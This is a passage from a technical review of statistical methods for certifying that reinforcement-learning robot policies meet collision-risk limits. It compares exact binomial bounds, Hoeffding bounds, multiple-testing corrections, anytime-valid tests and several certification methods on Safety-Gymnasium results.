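| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30 million |
| 0.001% (10⁻⁵) | 299,572 | 460,515 | 300 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more test episodes, but making the risk limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

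The 95% column is close to 3/p because −ln(0.05) is 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is nearly p for small p. After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero. They credit it to Hanley and give it for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

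The test in the last row of the table is feasible in a fast simulator, where Kim and colleagues needed at least as many actions just to collect their internal test data. A real robot that takes ten actions per second would need almost a year of continuous driving, and if the test allows no collisions, it would have to start again after each one.

If the limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to each action instead of each episode, 299 collision-free episodes are enough, provided each episode can have at most one collision.

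### The cost of caution

A strict test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes has half the failure rate allowed by a 1% limit, but its chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure is only 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. The zero-failure test is the shortest test that can show a policy meets the limit, but it only makes sense for a policy much safer than the limit.

A longer test can allow some failures. All the tests below have a risk limit of 1% and a confidence level of 95%:

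| Failures allowed | Episodes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |

GS and colleagues list the minimum number of test episodes for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. The test needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, and 2,275 with 100, which is an observed rate of 4.4%. The closer the policy's true rate is to the limit, the longer the test has to be. The designer can estimate that rate from development episodes to choose a row of the list, as long as those episodes don't count towards the test.

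Vincent and colleagues checked this trade-off on MuJoCo's Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They required its body to stay within a certain range of heights in at least 70% of runs and allowed a 20% chance of accepting an unsafe policy. They generated 20 policies from random action sequences and tested each one 1,000 times, with ten new runs per test. The acceptance rates closely matched the binomial formula, and unsafe policies were accepted less than 20% of the time. But with only ten runs, by the same formula, a policy that fails in 20% of runs, which is within the 30% limit, would pass only 38% of the time, compared with 91% with 100 runs.

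Extending a short test when the result is close is valid only with a correction for the repeated looks at the data, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a fixed number of episodes. GS and colleagues recommend a similar approach, adding episodes only while the policy still has a chance of passing. Suppose a tester uses their list and accepts a policy after 45 episodes if there are no failures. Otherwise, the tester continues to 77 episodes and accepts if there is at most one failure in total. If there are more, the tester goes on to 105 episodes and accepts with at most two. A policy whose true failure rate is exactly 5% then passes about 18% of the time, when the tester intended at most 10%.

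### Why other formulas do worse near zero

*Hoeffding's inequality* is a popular alternative because it applies to any average of independent results within a known range. For results between 0 and 1, it puts the true average at most

√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

above the observed one, with confidence 1 − α. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, this gives an upper bound of 1.2% at 95% confidence. The exact bound is 0.03%, about 40 times lower.

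Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it is the same for every failure count. It has to be wide enough for a policy that fails half the time, where the count varies most, even though the count varies far less when the failure rate is near zero. The gap between Hoeffding's bound and the exact bound grows as the limit gets stricter. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁵ would take about 15 billion clean episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and 300,000 with the exact bound.

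The usual normal approximation has the opposite problem. At 95% confidence its upper bound is

k/n + 1.645 × √((k/n) × (1 − k/n) / n)

The normal approximation to the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is zero when there are no failures, even after a single episode. With one failure in 299 episodes it is 0.88%, while the exact bound is about 1.6%. A tester who used the approximation with a 1% limit would accept a policy with zero or one failure in 299 episodes. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 20% of the time, which is four times the intended error rate of 5%.

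Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the actual confidence level of normal-approximation intervals is erratic in far more cases than people realize, and warned that common textbook rules for when the approximation is safe are misleading. There's no good reason to use it for a collision rate that is supposed to be near zero, since the exact bound takes one line of code.

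*Conformal prediction*, which predicts a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate, can also lead to invalid safety claims. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) criticize several papers for using one version of it to certify failure probabilities. In their example, the method uses the results of two runs to predict the next. If at least one run was safe, it predicts "safe". If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but gives no information.

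The guarantee covers both kinds of prediction together. If the system fails more often than the target allows, only the useless predictions are reliable enough, and the method meets its guarantee by making them often enough. Someone who sees the prediction "safe" therefore can't conclude with the stated confidence that the failure probability is below the target. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial methods such as Clopper–Pearson instead. They also dispute a remark by Vincent and colleagues that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound when outcomes are yes or no. The dispute doesn't affect the Clopper–Pearson bound, whose proof uses only the binomial distribution.

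### Counting useless policies as failures

A robot that never moves is unlikely to collide, so a test that counts only collisions can certify a useless policy. In October 2026, GS and colleagues proposed CORE-RL, a test procedure for buyers who can run a policy but can't inspect it. An episode counts as a failure if

the policy misses its task goal, or its total cost exceeds d

where d is now a cost budget for each individual episode. The buyer defines the goal, the cost and the budget, and the seller's own training objective doesn't matter.

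They tried this on four training algorithms: PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. TRPO is an older relative of PPO that directly limits how much each update can change the policy. Each algorithm trained one policy on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal1, the same task with a car, and a task in which a four-legged "ant" has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each policy trained for 10 million steps, and the Lagrangian versions had a cost limit of 25.

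Each finished policy then ran for 10,000 episodes without any disturbance. The budget was 100 and the risk limit 5%:

| Task | Algorithm | Missed goal | Cost above 100 | Either failure | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | fail |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | fail |
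| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | fail |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | fail |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
| Point | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | fail |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | fail |
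| Point | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | fail |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |

Only two of the 12 policies passed, and testing for just one kind of failure would have given very different results. On the car and point tasks, PPO and TRPO always reached a goal but often went far over budget. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget much more often on these tasks but missed the goal too often.

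The TRPO-Lagrangian car would have passed a separate 5% test for each kind of failure, with upper bounds of 2.0% and 3.4%. But only four of the 10,000 episodes had both kinds, so the combined failure rate is nearly the sum of the two rates, and its upper bound is 5.1%. Passing two separate tests at 5% shows only that the combined rate is at most 10%.

This rejection was also narrow. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence across nine noise settings at once, so they computed each bound at 98.9%. At 90% confidence for this test alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. In their other experiments, the same car failed 481 and 459 times in two more sets of 10,000 episodes without disturbances. The failure rate over all 30,000 episodes is 4.7%, so the true rate is probably just under the limit. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.7% would pass this test only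 about one time in five, even with 10,000 episodes.

The PPO-Lagrangian ant's cost exceeded 100 in 79.7% of episodes, so by Markov's inequality its average cost was at least 79.7. That is more than three times the limit of 25 that training was supposed to enforce. With the same multiplier settings, the TRPO-Lagrangian policies averaged about 29 to 30 on the three tasks, which is also above the limit but by much less.

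These results don't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is the better algorithm. Each policy came from a single training seed, and another seed could have given PPO-Lagrangian a much safer ant. The 10,000 test episodes measure one frozen policy precisely, which is what a buyer needs, but they don't measure how much results would vary across training runs.

The two passes depend heavily on the budget. For the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot, GS and colleagues also report the upper bound at other budgets, averaged over nine settings with little or no disturbance. It is 3.3% at a budget of 100, 19.9% at 50 and 47.5% at 25. So even a policy whose average cost is not far above 25 may exceed 25 in almost half of its episodes.

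These budgets are all much looser than a limit on collisions would be. A point robot that spends 100 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards still counts as safe in the table. To certify a low collision rate, the same procedure would need a budget of zero, and these policies would probably do badly with that budget.

### Bounds on reward and on the worst costs

GS and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to give a lower bound on each policy's average reward. The bound is practically useless for the goal tasks, where the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot had an average reward of 21.7 but a lower bound of −278.3.

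The reason is that Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of possible rewards. A margin of 300 after 10,000 episodes implies an assumed range of 20,000. If the reward had been shown to stay within a range of 100, the margin would have been 1.5. The ant's average reward is much larger, at 2,863, so its lower bound of 2,563 is more useful. The range for cost is 1,000, and the upper bound on the point robot's average cost is 44.3, compared with an observed 29.3.

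An operator may care more about the worst episodes than about the average. Vincent and colleagues give bounds on two measures of how bad those episodes are, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

The bound on value-at-risk is simply one of the observed costs. Suppose the operator wants a cost that at most 1% of episodes exceed. The tester sorts the n observed costs from lowest to highest and takes the kth, where k is the smallest number for which

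P(at most k − 1 of n episodes fall in the cheapest 99%) ≥ 1 − α

treating each episode as having a 99% chance of falling there. With 299 episodes and 95% confidence, k is 299, so the bound is the highest cost in the test. This is the zero-failure test in another form, because if all 299 episodes stay within a budget, so does the highest cost. With more episodes, the tester can ignore a few of the highest costs. The method needs no assumption about how large a cost can be.

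Bounds on the average cost and on CVaR need a known maximum cost. Without one, a cost that occurs once in a million episodes could be large enough to dominate the average, and the test would almost certainly miss it. To compute the bounds, Vincent and colleagues raise the lowest fraction ε of the episode costs to the maximum, where ε is Hoeffding's margin from above, √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). They then average the altered costs, or only the highest of them for CVaR.

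For the point robot the maximum cost is 1,000. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 1.2%, so the altered list has 1.2% of its episodes at a cost of 1,000. This raises the estimated average by at most 12.2. The effect on the worst 5% of episodes is much larger, because the added episodes make up almost a quarter of them and contribute 245 to their average by themselves. For the worst 1%, the bound is 1,000 whatever the robot did. In general, a bound on the worst fraction r needs at least

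n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2r²)

episodes before it can be lower than the maximum. At r = 1% that is about 15,000 episodes.

Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on three simulated robots. They computed each bound 1,000 times at 80% confidence, using 100 new runs each time, and compared the results with an estimate from 10,000 runs. Each bound held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on value-at-risk and failure probability were fairly tight, while those on the average and CVaR were somewhat loose.

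For a very low collision rate, it makes sense to record only whether each episode fails and use the exact binomial bound. At a risk level of 10⁻⁵, a CVaR bound would need about 15 billion episodes to be informative at all, 50,000 times as many as the zero-failure test.

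## Choosing among policies and thresholds without invalidating the test

The exact bound covers one policy, frozen before its test begins. Developers usually have several candidates, such as policies trained with different seeds, snapshots saved during training, and copies of one policy with different filter thresholds. If they test all of them and deploy one that passes, the stated confidence no longer holds.

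Suppose that 20 policies all exceed the risk limit and that each has a 5% chance of passing its test anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a similar figure for a stricter test. With 50 candidates and a 1% error rate for each, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 39.5%. If the candidates all run on the same layouts, their results are no longer independent, and the chance for the 20 policies could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

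Tuning a threshold also means choosing among candidates. Kim and colleagues' bias correction does this by shifting the filter's threshold until the estimated risk matches the limit. Picking the best of the risk limits they tried on the robot would also be such a choice.

### Choose first, then test once

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy and threshold on one set of episodes and test them on another. The exact bound then applies as if there had been only one candidate. With 100 development episodes for each of 20 policies and a zero-failure test at a 1% limit, selection takes 2,000 episodes and the test takes 299.

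As before, the development episodes can't count towards the test. If all 20 policies fail in 2% of episodes, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them completes its 100 development episodes without a failure.

If the chosen policy fails the test, testing the runner-up creates a second chance of certifying an unsafe policy by mistake, even on new episodes. A developer who wants this option has to plan for it, for example by allowing each of the two tests a 2.5% error rate. Each test then requires 368 collision-free episodes instead of 299.

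One of Lu and Yi's training algorithms ends with a test on fresh episodes. It accepts the trained policy only if the observed violation rate plus a margin is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". Their formula is inefficient because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it requires at least 295,000 test episodes.

### Dividing the error rate among the candidates

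The *Bonferroni correction* allows a developer to test every candidate and keep all that pass. With K candidates and a total error rate of 5%, the developer tests each candidate at an error rate of 5%/K. Each unsafe candidate then passes with probability at most 5%/K, and there are at most K of them, so the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is at most 5%. This holds even if the results are dependent, so all the candidates can run on the same layouts.

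| Candidates | Error rate for each | Clean episodes for each, at a 1% limit | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 11,940 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 75,700 |

The number of episodes per candidate grows only with the logarithm of K, so each of 100 candidates needs about two and a half times as many episodes as a single candidate would. Testing all 100 therefore takes about 250 times as many episodes as testing one. The longer test also rejects more good policies. A policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes has a 74% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure, but only a 55% chance of completing 597.

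### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Filter thresholds have a natural order, since a stricter filter should allow fewer collisions. *Fixed-sequence testing* uses this order. The developer tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% error rate, and stops at the first failure.

No correction for testing several thresholds is necessary, because the procedure stops at the first one that fails. It can wrongly accept a threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

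Suppose a policy is tested at five thresholds, with 1,049 episodes at each and a 1% limit on the failure rate. A single test at 95% confidence allows up to five failures. To keep 95% confidence across all five tests, the Bonferroni correction requires 99% confidence at each threshold, which allows only three failures.

| Threshold | Failures | Fixed order | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0 | accept | accept |
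| Second | 1 | accept | accept |
| Third | 4 | accept | reject |
| Fourth | 8 | reject and stop | reject |
| Loosest | 5 | not considered | reject |

The loosest threshold had few enough failures to pass a test of its own, but accepting it here would invalidate the guarantee. The order also has to be fixed before anyone sees the test results. A poor order doesn't make the procedure unsafe, but one bad candidate near the front can prevent all the good ones after it from being accepted.

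### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned these rules into a general procedure for setting the adjustable parts of a trained model. Applied to collisions, it has four steps:

1. List a finite number of settings before looking at the test data.
2. For each setting, calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. This is F(k; q) from the exact bound, with q equal to the risk limit.
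3. Apply Bonferroni, a fixed order, or any other rule that limits the chance of even one wrong acceptance.
4. Deploy any of the accepted settings. If there are none, deploy nothing.

The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every accepted setting meets the limit. The developer can therefore choose among the accepted settings by any criterion, including reward in the same test episodes. In the example above, the developer could pick whichever of the first three thresholds had the highest reward. As with the exact bound, the test episodes must be independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work.

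Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible rule that gives each setting a share of the error rate. When a setting passes, the procedure transfers its share to other settings along a graph that the developer drew in advance. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with the whole 5%, and the procedure transfers all of it to the next setting after each pass.

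### Stopping when the results look good

Stopping a fixed-size test as soon as the bound falls below the limit is another kind of selection, among stopping times instead of policies. One such plan, described earlier, raised the error rate from 10% to 18% with three looks at the data. With unlimited looks, a policy exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about the practice back to the 1940s. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

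They describe tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops. These *anytime-valid* tests work like a bet. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the policy fails in at least 1% of episodes. One possible bet has these payoffs:

- After a clean episode, the money is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After a failure, it is multiplied by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

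If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, it loses money on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability of ever turning one unit into 20 with such bets is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the total after every episode and accept the policy with 95% confidence as soon as it reaches 20 units.

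This takes 332 episodes with no failures, 587 with one and 842 with two. The fixed-size tests need 299, 473 and 628, so being able to stop at any time requires more episodes. But the betting test doesn't require the tester to guess the number of failures in advance. A policy with a true rate of 0.1% will eventually pass, after about 445 episodes on average.

The payoffs above suit a policy with a failure rate near 0.1%. With a policy at 0.5%, the tester would lose money on them, even though that rate is well within the limit. Payoffs of 0.995/0.99 and 0.5 would suit that policy better, but the test would still take about 1,940 episodes on average. A tester who is unsure which payoffs to use can start each bet with half a unit and accept the policy when the total reaches 20, as long as they fix the split before the test.

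With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni correction still applies, so the evidence for each policy has to reach 400 instead of 20. The tester can drop poor candidates early and spend the remaining episodes on promising ones. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn then Test that uses anytime-valid evidence in this way.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to rank robot policies by average performance. Ranking 20 policies involves 190 pairs, so Bonferroni would allow each comparison an error rate of only 0.026%. AnyRank instead reallocates the error rate along a graph as it settles comparisons, and it runs more trials of the policies that are hard to tell apart. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. A ranking is a good way to choose which policy to test, but it doesn't show that the best policy meets a collision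 limit.

### Bounding every policy at once: Bellman certificates

All of these methods test a list of candidates. Lu and Yi's September 2026 method instead uses one data set to cover every policy in a large class. It collects data on how the environment responds to each action, and these data are equally relevant to every policy.

Their *Bellman distributional certificate* keeps track of how much of the cost budget is left. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of exceeding the budget from state s at step h, with b remaining. If the policy takes action a, at a cost of w, then

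q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − w, h + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value is 1 if b has fallen below zero by the last step and 0 otherwise. The program works backwards from the last step to the first.

For example, suppose a robot makes three moves, each with a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 1, and the budget is 1. Before the last move, the probability of exceeding the budget is 0 if nothing has been spent and 10% if the budget is used up. One move earlier, these probabilities are 1% and 19%. At the start, the probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2.8%.

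The true transition probabilities P are unknown, so the program estimates them from n samples for each state-action pair. It builds a confidence set around each estimate and uses the worst probabilities in the set at every step. If the data show only that the chance of a cost is at most 15% per move, the bound in the example rises to 6.1%. Rounding costs up and the budget down keeps the calculation conservative.

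With high probability, all the confidence sets contain the true values. When they do, the bound holds for every policy in the class at once, including one that an optimizer chose using the same data. Testing each policy separately would be infeasible, since 100 states and four actions allow about 10⁶⁰ simple deterministic policies.

The price is a large number of samples. To find a policy that meets the limit and comes within ε of the best reward, the total number of samples must be at least

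C × d₀ × |S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

multiplied by logarithmic factors. |S||A| is the number of state-action combinations, d₀ is the largest number of states that can follow any one of them, γ is the discount factor and C is a constant. The margin ρ is the amount by which the comparison policy must stay below the risk limit. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

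With γ = 0.99, a 1% limit and a margin of half the limit, the last term alone is 4 million samples per combination. At a limit of 10⁻⁵, it is 4 trillion. The number of samples actually needed at such a strict limit is probably much lower, because the formula doesn't account for rare events being easier to bound than common ones.

The assumptions exclude most robots, because they require a finite number of states and actions, known costs, and a simulator that can start from any state. Splitting the range of each of the 60 numbers in the PointGoal1 observation in two would give about 10¹⁸ states. Lu and Yi also assume a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the certificate, but they don't claim that it would run in a reasonable time.

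If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved", which means the data are insufficient to certify any policy in the class. A safe one may still exist. In a test on a simulated power grid with a battery, the risk limit was 15%. With 1,500 samples per combination, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best one in all 60. A baseline with a limit on expected cost returned nothing even at 10,000 samples.

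### Staying close to a tested policy: SPoRt

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a base policy that has already passed a test and limit how far a new policy may depart from it. In every state, no action may be more than r times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy. Over an episode of T steps, this gives

P(violation, new policy) ≤ r^T × P(violation, base policy)

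The probability of any one episode that ends in a violation is a product of action and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, and each of the T action probabilities is at most r times as large under the new policy, so the episode is at most r^T times as likely. Summing over all such episodes gives the same bound on the total probability of a violation. The bound applies to every policy within the ratio, so the developer can select any of them during training without a new test. The developer also knows the bound before running the new policy.

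r^T grows quickly with the number of steps. With r = 1.01 and 100 steps it is 2.7, so a tested bound of 1% for the base policy becomes a bound of 2.7% for the new policy. Over the 1,000 steps of a PointGoal1 episode, the factor is about 21,000, which makes the bound useless unless the base policy's bound is below 1 in 21,000. A ratio of 1.01 also leaves the new policy little room to improve on the base policy. If each action is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, the mean can move by only about 1% of the base policy's standard deviation.

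Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They reduced the control frequency tenfold and limited episodes to 21 steps to keep the factor small. About 10,000 episodes of the base policy gave a bound of 0.9%. Allowing a ratio of 1.12 raised the bound to 10% and shortened successful episodes by only 2.1%. At a ratio of about 1.25, the bound reached 100%.

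The new policies were much safer than that. For ratios up to 1.25, tests of 1,000 episodes gave upper bounds of around 2.5%. When the policy trained under the ratio limit, the tested bound stayed around 2.5% even at a ratio of 100, and successful episodes were 14% shorter. It is therefore better to run 1,000 test episodes when possible. The advance bound is mainly useful if the new policy has to learn on real hardware, where even its first episodes have to be safe.

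### Calibrating the departure: conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the permitted departure from data. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀ and a more ambitious policy π₁, and mixes them by capping the second:

new policy ∝ min(π₁, β × π₀)

As β increases, the mixture changes from nearly the safe policy to π₁. The program raises β step by step and stops before the mixture's estimated risk exceeds the limit. It estimates this risk from data collected with the safe policy, giving more weight to actions that the mixture would take more often than the safe policy would, and adds one imaginary observation with the maximum loss.

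The guarantee holds on average, which is much weaker than holding with high confidence. The expected loss, over both the calibration data and future use, is at most the limit plus a slack term. The slack depends on how smoothly the weights change with β and how much changing one data point can change β. If all the weights were equal, 99 clean observations plus the imaginary one would be enough for a 1% limit, because (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1%, whereas a 95% confidence bound would need 299 clean observations.

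If the risk averages 1% over calibration sets, one set in ten could still lead to a policy with a 10% risk, as long as the other nine lead to policies with no risk. By Markov's inequality, a 1% average gives 95% confidence only that the risk of the chosen policy is below 20%. An operator who deploys one robot after one calibration should want a high-confidence bound on the risk of the chosen policy, not just a bound on the average.

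Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data for regression models and on designing sequences that imitate molecules, with risk limits of 20% and higher. In the sequence task, the share of infeasible designs rose to nearly 80% without control, and moderate risk limits improved the results by avoiding wasted attempts. None of the experiments involved robot collisions. For a long episode, the weights would be products of many action ratios, so they would probably show the same explosive growth as in SPoRt.

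### Scenario optimisation

*Scenario optimisation* applies when a developer tunes a few numbers until a design works on every sampled episode. The samples are not held out, and the theory corrects for this by counting the tuned numbers. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, state the theorem in a form that also allows the developer to discard some failed episodes. If none are discarded, the condition for m tuned numbers and N episodes is

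P(at most m − 1 failures in N episodes) ≤ error rate

where the probability is for a failure rate exactly at the limit. This is the exact binomial test with m − 1 failures allowed. Tuning one number therefore takes 299 clean episodes for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, tuning two takes 473, and tuning six takes 1,049. Each further number costs as much as one more permitted failure.

The theorem requires a convex optimization problem, and training a neural network is not convex. Even if the theorem applied, a network with 10,000 weights would need about a million collision-free episodes. The method is better suited to choosing a few settings around a finished policy, such as a speed limit and a safety distance, if that problem can be made convex.

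Singh and Easwaran instead keep the policy fixed and fit a simple boundary, with at most five numbers, around the states it visits. Using 10,000 episodes, they certified with 99.999% confidence that a simulated navigation policy was safe in 99.7% of episodes. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit a stricter and a looser boundary, then train the policy further on states between them. On a four-legged robot, this lowered the upper bound on violations from 41% to 18%, which is still far from a low collision rate.

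### Which method to use

| Method | What it assumes | What it needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, then test once | Independent test episodes | Separate development and test sets | The chosen policy meets the limit, with stated confidence |
| Learn then Test | Independent test episodes | A finite list, and an order if it uses one | All accepted settings meet the limit, with stated confidence |
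| Anytime-valid test | Independent test episodes | A betting rule chosen in advance | The same confidence at any stopping time |
| Bellman certificates | Finite states and actions, known costs, a capable planner | Many samples of every state-action combination | The returned policy meets the limit, with stated confidence |
| SPoRt | Unchanged environment, randomized base policy | A tested base policy and short episodes | A bound before the new policy runs, with the base test's confidence |
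| Conformal policy control | A safe starting policy, known action probabilities, stable calibration | Data from the safe policy | Average risk within the limit plus slack |
| Scenario optimisation | A convex problem with few tuned numbers | Independent sampled episodes | The tuned design meets the limit, with stated confidence |

In a fast simulator, choosing a policy on development episodes and testing it once on fresh ones is usually the best option, because new episodes are quick to generate and the guarantee needs the fewest assumptions. Fixed-sequence testing suits filter thresholds, which have an obvious order, when the developer wants the loosest one that is still safe. On real hardware, where every trial takes time and may cause damage, an anytime-valid test can save many trials if the policy is much safer than the limit.

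## Counting collisions over a fixed number of actions

The most direct way to check a finished policy is to count its collisions over a fixed number of actions, the *action budget*. Kim and colleagues counted 3 collisions in 10 million actions by their filtered robot, while PPO-Lagrangian policies with the same reward collided between 1,000 and 3,000 times. That difference is far too large to be due to chance in the test. But three collisions are too few to show that the robot stayed within a risk limit of 10⁻⁵, and much of the reduction could come from having any filter at all.

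### The experiment

The test consisted of 10,000 runs of 1,000 actions each on PointGoal1. When the robot enters a hazard, the program counts one collision and resets the environment, and the run continues from a fresh start until it has used up its 1,000 actions. Every system therefore gets the same budget however often it collides. (A technical problem cut a few of the baseline tests to between 9,000 and 10,000 runs, which could lower their counts by a tenth at most.)

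Kim and colleagues built three filtered systems, one on ordinary PPO and two on PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 1.5 and 0.5. They evaluated the systems at ten risk limits: 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 0.01, 0.1, four values just below 0.5, and one just above 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the last setting should let practically every action through.

The baselines are three kinds of policy without a filter:

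- PPO, which ignores collisions apart from the reset.
- PPO-Lagrangian, with cost limits from 0 to 2 collisions per 1,000 actions.
- PPO-Barrier, which learns a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates safe states from those that lead to a violation, and trains the policy to stay on the safe side.

Kim and colleagues also test two *ablations*, versions of the method with parts removed, which they call rejection sampling. Both leave the pretrained policy unchanged and train the classifier with *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers, which rewards a high predicted probability for each example's true label. The filter then rejects actions that this classifier labels unsafe, at the same ten risk limits. An earlier version of the paper describes the full method's lowest collision rates as "unattainable by all baseline methods".

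### Who had how much data

A method that needs a separate classifier could win simply by using more data. Kim and colleagues address this by training some baselines three times as long as the policies inside their own system. One epoch of training has 30,000 actions, because 30 processor cores run 1,000 each, so it is 30 times as long as an epoch in the test. In actions, the budgets are:

| Stage | Filtered PPO | Filtered PPO-Lagrangian | Longest-trained baselines |
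|---|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | 300 million | 300 million | 900 million |
| Collecting internal test data | 300–400 million | 400–500 million | none |
| Training policy and filter together | 30 million | 30 million | none |
| Total | 630–730 million | 730–830 million | 900 million |

The longest-trained baselines therefore had more data than the filtered systems, so the argument that data use was fair is sound. The filtered systems had no advantage in computing time either. An optimized version of the method took about twice as long to train as PPO with 300 million actions, while PPO with 900 million took about three times as long. A reduced version, with fewer records and a smaller model, added only about 20% to the training time and still did better than the baselines.

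The baselines used their extra data for more of the same training. An engineer with a PPO-Lagrangian policy that still collides and 300 million spare actions would probably use those actions to build a simple filter. The ablations come closer to that approach.

### From three collisions to a rate

Three collisions in 10 million actions is an observed rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per action, or one collision in about 3.3 million. The true rate could easily be higher. The *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives an upper confidence bound. If the expected number of collisions is m, the probability of seeing at most three is

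e^−m × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

This probability falls to 5% at m = 7.75. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 7.75 collisions per 10 million actions, which is 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ per action, or one collision per 1.3 million actions. The reasoning is the same as for the Clopper–Pearson bound, except that a run can contain more than one collision.

This bound applies to a system chosen before the test. If the three collisions belong to the best of ten thresholds, the Bonferroni correction reduces the permitted error from 5% to 0.5%, and the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. There were three filtered systems with ten thresholds each, so the correction may need to cover all 30 combinations, which gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The correction raises the bound only modestly because the probability of at most three collisions falls quickly as m grows.

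Comparing the robot with a baseline requires a bound on the ratio of their collision rates. Suppose the baseline had 1,000 collisions over the same number of actions in which the filtered robot had 3. If the baseline's true rate is R times the filtered robot's, each collision belongs to the filtered robot with probability 1/(1 + R). For 3 collisions out of 1,003, the exact binomial upper bound on this probability is 0.771%, so R is at least 129.

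| Correction | Upper bound per action | Reduction against 1,000 collisions | Reduction against 3,000 collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | at least 129-fold | at least 387-fold |
| Ten thresholds | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 91-fold | at least 273-fold |
| Thirty combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 80-fold | at least 241-fold |

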